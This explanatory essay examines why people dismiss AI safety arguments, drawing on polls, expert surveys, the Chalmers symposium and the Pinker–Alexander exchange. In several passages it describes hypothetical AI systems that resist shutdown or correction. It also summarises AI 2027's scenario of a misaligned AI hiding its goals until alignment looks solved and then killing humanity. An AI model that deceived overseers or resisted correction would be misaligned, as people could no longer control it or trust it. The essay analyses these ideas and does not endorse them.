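# Why people reject AI safety arguments before examining them: science fiction, tone and threatened human achievement

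## What the safety arguments say, who rejects them, and what makes a rejection reflexive

An AI safety argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophe, including human extinction, unless people develop it with great care. Some people examine these arguments and find them weak, while others reject them before looking at the premises. Writers have proposed three reasons for these early rejections: the warnings resemble science fiction, the tone of the people giving them puts listeners off, and the conclusion seems to belittle human achievements.

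### The argument in four premises

Advocates differ in the details, but most versions share four premises:

1. Capability: people can build AI systems more capable than humans.
2. Goals: what such systems pursue may not match what humans want.
3. Correction: such systems could resist attempts to change them or switch them off.
4. Catastrophe: the result could be disastrous for humanity as a whole.

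The capability premise is about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many discussions focus on a nearer milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means a system that matches or beats human experts across a wide range of work.

The goals premise concerns misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Developers train a modern system by reinforcing some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue.

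The correction premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system some reason to pursue certain sub-goals. One example is staying switched on, because a system that is off cannot finish its task. This reasoning does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious.

Together, these premises describe a system that outperforms people, pursues the wrong goal and prevents people from stopping it. Such a system would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Because either outcome would be permanent, engineers could not learn from the failure and try again, as they ordinarily do.

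A person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe goes by the half-joking name p(doom). For the route through the four premises it is a product:

p(doom) = P(capability) × P(wrong goals, given capability) × P(resistance, given both) × P(catastrophe, given all three)

Someone who gives each of the four steps 90% arrives at about 66%, and someone who gives each 50% arrives at about 6%. Someone who gives three steps 90% and the fourth 10% arrives at about 7%. The last two people would report nearly the same figure, but only the one who gave the fourth step 10% can name a specific premise behind it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the estimate into four component probabilities, and adds that scenarios with the same total can have very different implications for economic growth and welfare.

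Expert estimates of the chance that AI leads to "doom" cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, puts the chance at effectively zero. These numbers are hard to compare because many of these people give no time limit, and some use "doom" to mean extinction while others use it to mean lasting disempowerment. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a mean estimate of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, though a minority of very high answers can pull up a mean.

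### What the polls found

Most Americans now agree with some version of the conclusion. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025 and asked how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% in total, because of rounding). The other 47% thought it unlikely.

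Three more polls appeared in September 2026, after a researcher's public resignation over safety led to news coverage of extinction. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found most Americans worried about the less drastic risk that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of a national sample of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten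 human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% had little or no concern.

The events of September and the wording of the questions each explain part of the gap between 53% and 73%. People can more easily admit to concern about extinction than say it is likely, since someone who puts the chance at 2% can still be very concerned. "Could potentially threaten" is also a weaker claim than "will destroy". In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. When YouGov asked in a separate survey about "a technology" ending the human race, without singling out AI, the figure was 41%.

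The Yahoo/YouGov results also show that people don't hold these views firmly. From the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, so at least 24% thought both were likely. On a separate question, only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, six points fewer than the share who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The published results list no "not sure" option for the predictions, although most other questions in the survey had one, so people without a view had to lean one way or the other.

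### Assent, priority and action

Agreeing with a statement in a poll is easier than ranking the problem above others, which means moving something else down the list, or acting on it, which takes time or money. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, that measured both agreement and ranking. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue, which means that more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other matters higher.

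There is less evidence about whether people act on these fears. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, compares the polls with a London march of about 300 people in February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest yet on AI safety. The essay also notes that AI was not among the sixteen domestic worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey. But Gallup fixed that list in advance, so it is weak evidence of what people would have named for themselves. The march, the Gallup survey and Jain's poll also all took place before September, and priorities may have shifted since.

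The gap has ordinary explanations. The Yahoo/YouGov question asked about a disaster "at some point in the future", which is less pressing than this month's rent. A voter may also believe the warning but see nothing useful to do about it. Or the voter may never have expected a disaster, and may have used the question to express a general dislike of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans trusted the leaders of those companies little or not at all.

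Large majorities also support limits on AI. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI to stay under human control. These answers do not show that people accept the four premises. When Quinnipiac's respondents were asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A person can want strict rules because of fraud, surveillance or weapons and have no opinion about misaligned superintelligence.

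In polls, the average American agrees that AI might end humanity but ranks it low, a response that calls for a different explanation from the three considered here. People who dismiss the idea outright are a minority of the public, and a study of rejection can find them more easily in particular groups.

Politics has recently become one such dividing line. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026) reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes another poll from that month, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Political loyalty can explain a gap that opened in three years more easily than a likeness to science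 fiction can, since liberals and conservatives have presumably seen the same films. Loyalty is an especially plausible explanation because President Trump has dismissed the fears.

The more relevant groups here are people who discuss AI for a living: academics, critics of the technology industry and some AI researchers. Many critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. According to SmarterArticles, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made this argument in September 2026, when she called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues.

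### Why AI experts disagree

The most direct evidence on researchers is Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference. About one in ten replied, giving 111 respondents, of whom 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Four of the statements roughly correspond to denials of each premise.

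| Premise | Statement in the survey | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Goals | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Correction | We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
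| Catastrophe | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The means run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the objections match the steps of the argument only loosely. "Too far away" is about timing and leaves open whether anyone could ever build such a system, and "overstated" is closer to a judgment of the whole argument than to a denial of its last step.

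The disagreement is spread across several premises. Between 35% and 43% of respondents agreed with each of the four denials, and those who thought the risks overstated were also more likely to think of AI as a tool and to trust that it could be switched off. Field describes two outlooks, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Yet 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% called those risks overstated, at least a fifth of respondents held both opinions. The two are consistent, because someone can think the danger is smaller than advocates claim and still worth researchers' attention.

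Many respondents did not know the literature they were judging. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off our AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises.

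The causation could also run the other way, since a researcher who finds the whole subject silly will not read about it and will then score low on familiarity. The link is also weak in places. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. In the same survey, Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings and one a magazine piece on AI that left out existential risk. Opinions hardly moved, whichever text people read. This is slight evidence against simple ignorance as the explanation, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about twenty per text, and people can't learn much from a five-minute extract.

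People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer than people who find it tiresome, in which case the survey understates rejection. Field gathered the answers before February 2025, and expert opinion on how far off AGI is changes quickly.

### What counts as reflexive

Reflexive resistance here means rejecting an argument because of some feature of the message, the messenger or the conclusion, without examining the premises. A listener hears "robots", dislikes the speaker or finds the conclusion intolerable, and considers the argument no further. Four other things can look the same to an observer.

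Reasoned disagreement is the most important of them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, along with the premises behind each. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their reasoning first diverged. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of these root disagreements but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the disagreements but 11% of the premises. Present facts and values each made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. In the pairing of LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety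 measures to keep up and whether a failure would leave time to recover.

This is good evidence that the public argument among experts has substance, but it cannot show that reflexive resistance is rare. Guests on a podcast that runs for hours have to give reasons, and people who simply dismiss the subject are seldom invited. The method also assumes that speakers are coherent and adds premises they left out, which it did at least once for three quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection. If a guest had rejected the argument on instinct, the software would have supplied a premise for him. Koçak and colleagues say that they analysed expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion.

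Ignorance is a separate case. Someone who has never heard the argument, or has rejected only a caricature of it, has not rejected the argument itself. The remedy is a better explanation. If the person still resists after a good explanation, the resistance has another cause.

Self-interest can also lead people to reject safety arguments. A programmer whose salary depends on AI, for example, has a motive to think it is safe. But this motive doesn't reliably predict what people believe. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had all mentioned p(doom) estimates of about 10 to 25% and had kept building AI. The Express Tribune reported that by September 2026 all three were calling for slower development. Some people also suspect self-interest behind the leaders' warnings, which 26% of respondents in the Politico poll took for marketing.

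Predictions of the end of the world have a bad record, so somebody who hears a new one may reasonably start with a low prior before studying the details. Unlike a reflexive rejection, a reasonable low prior changes when evidence comes in, and the person who holds it treats equally strange claims on other subjects the same way. A low prior is also a weaker reason to ignore the risk than people sometimes think. The philosopher David Chalmers remarks in *The Singularity* (2012) that even a 1% chance of runaway machine intelligence within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it now.

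Two tests help to separate reflexive resistance from these neighbours.

The premise test is whether a person can name a premise they reject. In Field's survey, respondents could write down what they found implausible in their reading. One answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected that the writer had extended a trend line naively, and that the underlying process might plateau. The second respondent identified a step in the argument and gave a reason to doubt it. The first made a sweeping denial and complained about style. That respondent may have had a worked-out objection, but did not state it.

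The test makes errors in both directions. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50% chance reasons soundly in giving the conclusion about 6%, but has no single premise to name as the one they reject. A layperson who defers to a trusted expert cannot name one either. The test can also pass people who rejected the argument reflexively, because clever people find reasons after the fact, and a questionnaire that lists four objections to tick makes that easier.

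The swap test, which is more reliable, checks whether a person would still object if the same claim came in another genre or from another speaker, such as in an insurance report instead of a film plot, or from a retired general instead of a young man on a podcast. If the objection disappears, the person was not objecting to the premises. Some change is reasonable, because a speaker's knowledge and honesty are evidence about whether a claim is true. Nobody can hear the same argument for the first time twice, so the test can't be run on one individual and requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions.

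### Seven sceptics in 2012

Chalmers unintentionally provided material for the premise test. He had published an article on the singularity, the idea that machines which design better machines could bring about a rapid rise to superintelligence. Twenty-six commentaries followed in a journal symposium, and *The Singularity* (2012) is his reply to them. The original article set out three premises and a conclusion:

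1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI above the human level soon after.
3. If there is AI above the human level, there will soon be AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI of this last kind before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the systems. The argument covers only the capability premise of the safety argument, not goals, correction or catastrophe. Chalmers numbered the steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to be clear about which premise was at fault, as the test requires.

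By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. Of those seven, three engaged his arguments in detail. Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary computers can never create the more powerful class of machine that he thought the conclusion requires. Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit and stop there. Chalmers replied that his definitions already required each step to be of at least a fixed size. Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could copy the brain, or rerun something like evolution, because both are so complex. Whether or not these objections are good, each disputes a specific part of the argument.

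The other four, Igor Aleksander, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, expressed their scepticism, in Chalmers's words, "without really engaging these arguments". Four out of seven seems a high proportion for professional thinkers who had the numbered premises in front of them.

These four rejections are not all reflexive. Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn held that intelligence is more than information-processing. Greenfield argued that AI would lack understanding, Heylighen that it would lack embodiment, and Nunn that it would lack culture. Chalmers replied that his argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information-processing, and that engineers could build a body and a social setting into an AI. He may be right, but people who think machines cannot have understanding have a reason to deny that there will be human-level AI, whether or not they put it in those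 terms. Aleksander addressed the premises more directly. He argued that existing AI shows the goal to be far off, which bears on the first premise, and that designing something cleverer than ourselves would take complete self-knowledge, which bears on the second.

Daniel Dennett, one of the mild sceptics, fails the premise test more plainly. He expressed a good deal of doubt, but his one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replies that this gives no reason to deny any of the premises. Dennett also thought that our dependence on the internet was a more important topic, which may be true but is not an objection to the argument.

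Four in seven is therefore an upper limit for this small group, and the true share is probably lower. The judge was also the author being criticised, and there were too few sceptics to estimate a rate for academics in general. The case is still useful because several of the usual irritants were missing. The commentators were answering a numbered argument by a well-known philosopher in an academic journal, with no film robots and no demand that anybody stop work, and several of them still did not address the premises. Because all 26 had read the same text, it would take the swap test to find out whether they would have done the same with another author's name on the article or a less odd word than "singularity" in its title.

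## "It sounds like science fiction" as an argument

People often answer a warning about AI by naming a film. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Written out in full, the remark becomes an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

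1. Resemblance: the AI catastrophe scenario resembles science fiction.
2. Purpose: science fiction writers aim for drama, not accuracy.
3. Conclusion: so the scenario is improbable.

Someone who says "it sounds like science fiction" only as a jibe has made no argument, but the reasoning they skip might still be sound.

### How closely the warnings resemble fiction

In both the films and the safety argument, a machine escapes human control. They differ in the parts that make the films exciting. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* show robot armies and a long war that humans have some hope of winning. The safety argument doesn't depend on robots or malice, and if one side is far more capable than the other, there may be little or no war. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen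 a film about humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

AI safety arguments resemble science fiction partly for historical reasons. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, describes how novelists borrow from scientists, who themselves grow up on novels. Vernor Vinge, who helped develop the idea of the singularity, was a computer scientist and a science fiction author. But the idea of a self-improving machine that sets off an "intelligence explosion" came earlier, from Jack Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

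Advocates also cite fiction. Drezner notes that Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, referred to *Jurassic Park* in a Financial Times essay warning about "God-like AI". Drezner attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of reasoning from whatever examples come to mind most easily. Few new technologies have threatened everyone at once, so experts and the public both draw on films. On this account, AI warnings resemble science fiction partly because they have few real precedents, which would be true of warnings about any unprecedented danger.

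### Fictional evidence

Few people on either side dispute the purpose premise. Grba argues that AI in science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but no valid foresight, because it is drama made for popular consumption. Yudkowsky, who wants people to take the warnings seriously, agrees that fiction is no guide to the future. He calls the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from invented events "generalization from fictional evidence".

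Yudkowsky's main reason is that stories have no probability distributions. A storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to many and admit not knowing which will happen. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boarding an alien spacecraft carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

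People can treat a film as evidence without believing it. Yudkowsky describes people who hear about a very smart AI and ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They know the war never happened, but they treat it as a historical case, as if it had taken place on another planet.

The rule against fictional evidence applies to both advocates and sceptics. Neither can cite *The Terminator* to show whether machines will turn on their makers, because nobody observed the events in the film. People on both sides have broken this rule. When someone cited a character in a Vinge novel as evidence that brain-computer interfaces would not make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a man who did not exist. The sceptic Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, did something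 similar in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb. To support his view that complex minds will have complex motives, he described a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that falls into despair when it learns that its purpose is to pass butter.

Some critics found the rule too strict. A blog post, *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), criticized futurists, including Yudkowsky, for dismissing science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. Yudkowsky distrusts even the middle position, in which a story suggests a possibility that someone then investigates by other means. He argues that anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one specific possibility out of an enormous number, with almost no evidence for it, and may never consider the others.

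If fiction writers don't aim for accuracy, their scenarios are uninformative about what will happen, but not reliably false. To count a forecast's resemblance to fiction against it, the sceptic must also assume that forecasts resembling fiction come true less often than other forecasts.

### How far resemblance lowers a probability

Suppose that the further premise is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Take a listener who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before noticing that it sounds like a film. Suppose also that 30% of true forecasts and 60% of false ones resemble fiction. These figures are only illustrative. Then:

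P(true, given resemblance) = (0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.03 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 5%

Of 1,000 forecasts of this kind, 100 would be true and 900 false. Fiction would resemble 30 of the true ones and 540 of the false ones, so 30 of the 570 forecasts that resemble fiction would be true. The resemblance therefore roughly halves the probability that a forecast is true, from 10% to about 5%. This is a real effect, but it is far too small to justify ignoring the subject.

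Many people who dismiss the warnings seem to have in mind a probability closer to 0.1%. Going from 10% to 0.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 110, which means that false forecasts would have to resemble fiction about 110 times as often as true ones. If 60% of false forecasts resemble fiction, then only about one true forecast in 185 could. That is hard to believe, because science fiction writers described space travel and tablet computers before either existed.

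A listener who starts lower, at 1%, ends at about 0.5% after the same adjustment, but that low result comes almost entirely from the starting figure, which needs its own justification. If the listener chose 1% because the idea sounded outlandish, lowering it further because the idea resembles a film counts the same strangeness twice.

*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* (“x-risk” is short for existential risk), an anonymous forum post, defends the further premise better than most sceptics do. The post considers the case for AI risk at least as strong as the case from ridicule, but holds that the latter deserves serious study. It concedes that earlier stories have often anticipated real progress. It then describes a selection effect in which bad ideas soon disappear if they are dull but keep circulating if they make good stories. Ideas that resemble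 fiction will therefore be worse, on average, than the other ideas that reach a listener.

An invented example shows how much this proves. Of 1,000 ideas, 100 are true, and half of the true ones and half of the false ones resemble fiction. A listener hears every idea that is true or resembles fiction, but only a tenth of the rest, which are both false and dull.

| Ideas the listener hears | Total | True | Share true |
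|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble fiction | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Do not resemble fiction | 95 | 50 | 53% |
| All | 595 | 100 | 17% |

Resemblance to fiction now lowers an idea's probability of being true from 17% to 10%. The likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1.8, close to the 1 to 2 of the first example. But 10% is also the share of true ideas among the original thousand. The filter made dull ideas more likely to be true by removing most of the false ones, but it didn't change how reliable the ideas that resemble fiction are.

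A reply under the post adds that the argument depends on science fiction's record of coming true. If writers choose ideas for looking cool, and that is unrelated to whether the ideas come true, then a prediction's resemblance to science fiction is not evidence for or against it. The record is also hard to interpret because engineers try to build what they have read about. They succeeded with tablets but not with jetpacks or flying cars.

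### The absurdity heuristic

Hardly anyone who says "science fiction" has estimated these rates. A simpler explanation is the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging a claim improbable because it sounds strange. This habit is often useful, since most strange claims are false and nobody has time to investigate them all. It fails when a claim sounds strange only because it is unfamiliar, which is bound to happen with some true claims about new technology.

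People who dismiss an AI safety argument as science fiction often also give reasons for rejecting it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument about the singularity in New York in 2009, and wrote afterwards that Chalmers's problem was reading too much science fiction and failing to snap out of the suspension of disbelief. On its own this remark would be reflexive resistance, but Pigliucci also made specific objections. He argued that trends in computing power are a poor guide to intelligence unless someone understands what causes intelligence. He added that Chalmers had not defined his terms, and that the proviso "absent defeaters" (unless something gets in the way) left the argument with very little content. He also asked why people could not simply unplug the machines, which challenges the correction premise.

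These objections would be just as strong if Chalmers had never read science fiction. Pigliucci's remark about his reading adds nothing to them, because it is only a guess about why Chalmers holds a view that Pigliucci had already decided was badly argued.

Cegłowski went further and defended judging by appearances. He called the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", but he also laid out Bostrom's argument in six premises and gave a series of objections to it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published in January 2017, answered them one by one. Three of the exchanges give the flavour:

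- Cegłowski argued that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier, so a disembodied AI might struggle to get its way with people. MIRI answered that software with an internet connection can hire people, and that humans are much easier to persuade, pay or blackmail than cats.
- Cegłowski's cleverest roommate did little but play *World of Warcraft*, which suggested that intelligence need not bring ambition. MIRI agreed that limited goals might be possible, but thought that commercial incentives favour systems that solve more problems faster, so researchers would have to work out how to build the limited kind.
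- Cegłowski pointed out that he could not make himself a great neurosurgeon by operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery. MIRI replied that this is one way in which software may differ from people, because a program can copy and modify its own code.

Apart from these arguments about the premises, Cegłowski defended judging by appearances. He imagined visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO is coming and who, after an hour's talk, have completely convinced their host. The host could take the "inside view" and judge their arguments on the merits, or take the "outside view" and conclude from the form and context that they are a cult. Cegłowski thought that AI risk should prompt the same suspicion. He drew on an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had noticed as a young man that he found every crank history convincing, including ones that contradicted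 each other, and had concluded that he could not trust his own sense of being convinced. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk as recently as June 2026.

MIRI accepted that looking like a crank is evidence against a claim, but held that argument "screens off" appearances, so a listener who has heard someone's reasons learns little more from how that person looks. MIRI also proposed that any verbal objection should work better against false claims than against true ones, which is another way of stating the likelihood ratio. Mockery fails this test, because someone can mock a clown as easily for saying that 2 + 2 = 4 as for saying that it equals 5. A proof that the clown's sum implies 0 = 1 passes, because it works only against the false sum. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against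 the Wrights for that reason would have lost money. "It sounds like science fiction" would have worked as well against the Wrights as against those earlier cranks.

Screening off depends on a listener who can tell good reasons from bad ones, a weakness MIRI's reply doesn't address. Cegłowski's worry was that clever people can "argue you into the ground". A listener who knows nothing about machine learning may be right to give the reasons less weight and the appearances more. For someone who can follow the argument, a commenter on the forum post is about right that rules of thumb help decide whether the details are worth examining, but should mostly give way to the details once those have been presented.

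### Detail and the AI 2027 scenario

Advocates sometimes bring the comparison with fiction on themselves by writing stories. The best known is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025 with Alexander as one of the co-authors. In its "race" ending, events run roughly as follows:

1. Developers build a superintelligent AI.
2. It pursues something that its makers did not intend.
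3. It bides its time until its alignment looks solved.
4. It brings cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and global stability.
5. It covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.
6. It finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment.
7. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities.
8. The infection spreads quietly to almost everyone.
9. A chemical spray triggers it, and most people die within hours.
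10. Drones kill the survivors.

If each of the ten steps has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.9^10, or about 35%. Ninety per cent is far too high for details such as the spray, so the true figure must be much lower. Readers tend not to feel this, because each detail that could turn out to be wrong also makes the story easier to picture. Yudkowsky calls such details "burdensome".

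The story is only one way the general argument could come true, so it can't be more probable than the general argument and may well be much less so. If there were twenty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the total chance would be 20%, even though each route was very unlikely. Ruling out one route, such as the chemical spray, would only lower the total to about 19%.

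A critic can still limit the total probability by disputing a premise that all the scenarios share, which does much more than disputing the plot of any one of them. If superintelligence has only a 5% chance of ever existing, then all the scenarios that begin with it have a combined probability of at most 5%, however many there are.

Both kinds of objection appeared in the autumn of 2026, in an exchange between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker. On 20 September Alexander, tired of hearing people like himself called "paranoid and preposterous", challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined but repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He insisted that he was attacking an idea, not a person. In November the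 magazine Quillette published his much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opens with the biological weapons passage from AI 2027, compares it to a comic song about nuclear war, and then reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI exterminating humanity at between one in five and one in three.

Alexander's one-in-five estimate is for extinction by AI in general, while the quoted passage describes only one route to it, with a dozen pathogens and a spray. A reader who finds the passage ridiculous has learned little about whether the estimate is too high. Pinker also notes that 2027 was AI 2027's "modal" year, meaning the single most likely one, and that it was about six weeks away. But its authors' medians were later, and the scenario puts the deaths in 2030, so 2027 is their date for the technology, not the extinction. Unlike a film, AI 2027 attached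 probabilities to its timing, which Yudkowsky says stories never do, and its authors have kept revising them. In November 2026, according to Wennerberg, they expected an AI able to match the researchers at an AI company to arrive sometime in 2027.

Pinker's objection to the capability premise is stronger. He argues that the scenarios wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, every scenario that depends on superintelligence becomes less likely.

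Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, had already replied to this objection in October. He said that his argument rests only on the observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, an earlier model in OpenAI's GPT series, and the expectation that later models will keep improving until they pass humans. He said it needs no particular storyline or theory of intelligence. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He also pointed out that in 2022 Pinker had doubted his prediction that larger models would get past mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 got the sum right, and by the time of the letter an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

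That record is good evidence against anyone who expects progress to stop at the current level, but it supports only the capability premise. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, identifies where Alexander and Pinker disagree about control. Both think that AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Pinker argues that an AI's dependence on humans for chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves.

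## What films and novels do to beliefs about AI

Most people see a dangerous AI on a screen before they hear a safety argument. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Some commentators complain that these stories make the public needlessly afraid of AI, while people who warn about AI complain that the films make a serious danger look silly.

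### The film version and the safety argument

AI in popular films differs in four ways from the AI described in the safety argument, and each difference is relevant to one of the argument's four premises.

| | Popular film | Safety argument | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The machine hates people or wants to rule them | The machine pursues some other goal, and people are in the way | Goals |
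| Form | A robot with a body and often a gun | Software that can act through networks, other machines and people | Correction |
| Onset | The machine suddenly wakes up | The machine becomes more capable, with no awakening | Capability |
| Ending | People fight back and win | People lose, and get no second attempt | Catastrophe |

Safety writers stress the difference in motive most. Eden (2016) writes in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for a London think tank, that in nearly all serious accounts of superintelligence, the danger comes from the machine's indifference rather than malevolence. He compares this to how humans treat other species. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction although nobody set out to exterminate it.

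The robot body is the feature of fictional AI that has spread furthest. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, asked people in the UK how they would describe AI to a friend, and 25% of the 622 answers mentioned robots. Software can run in many places at once, so switching it off is harder than locking in or shooting a robot, which is in one place.

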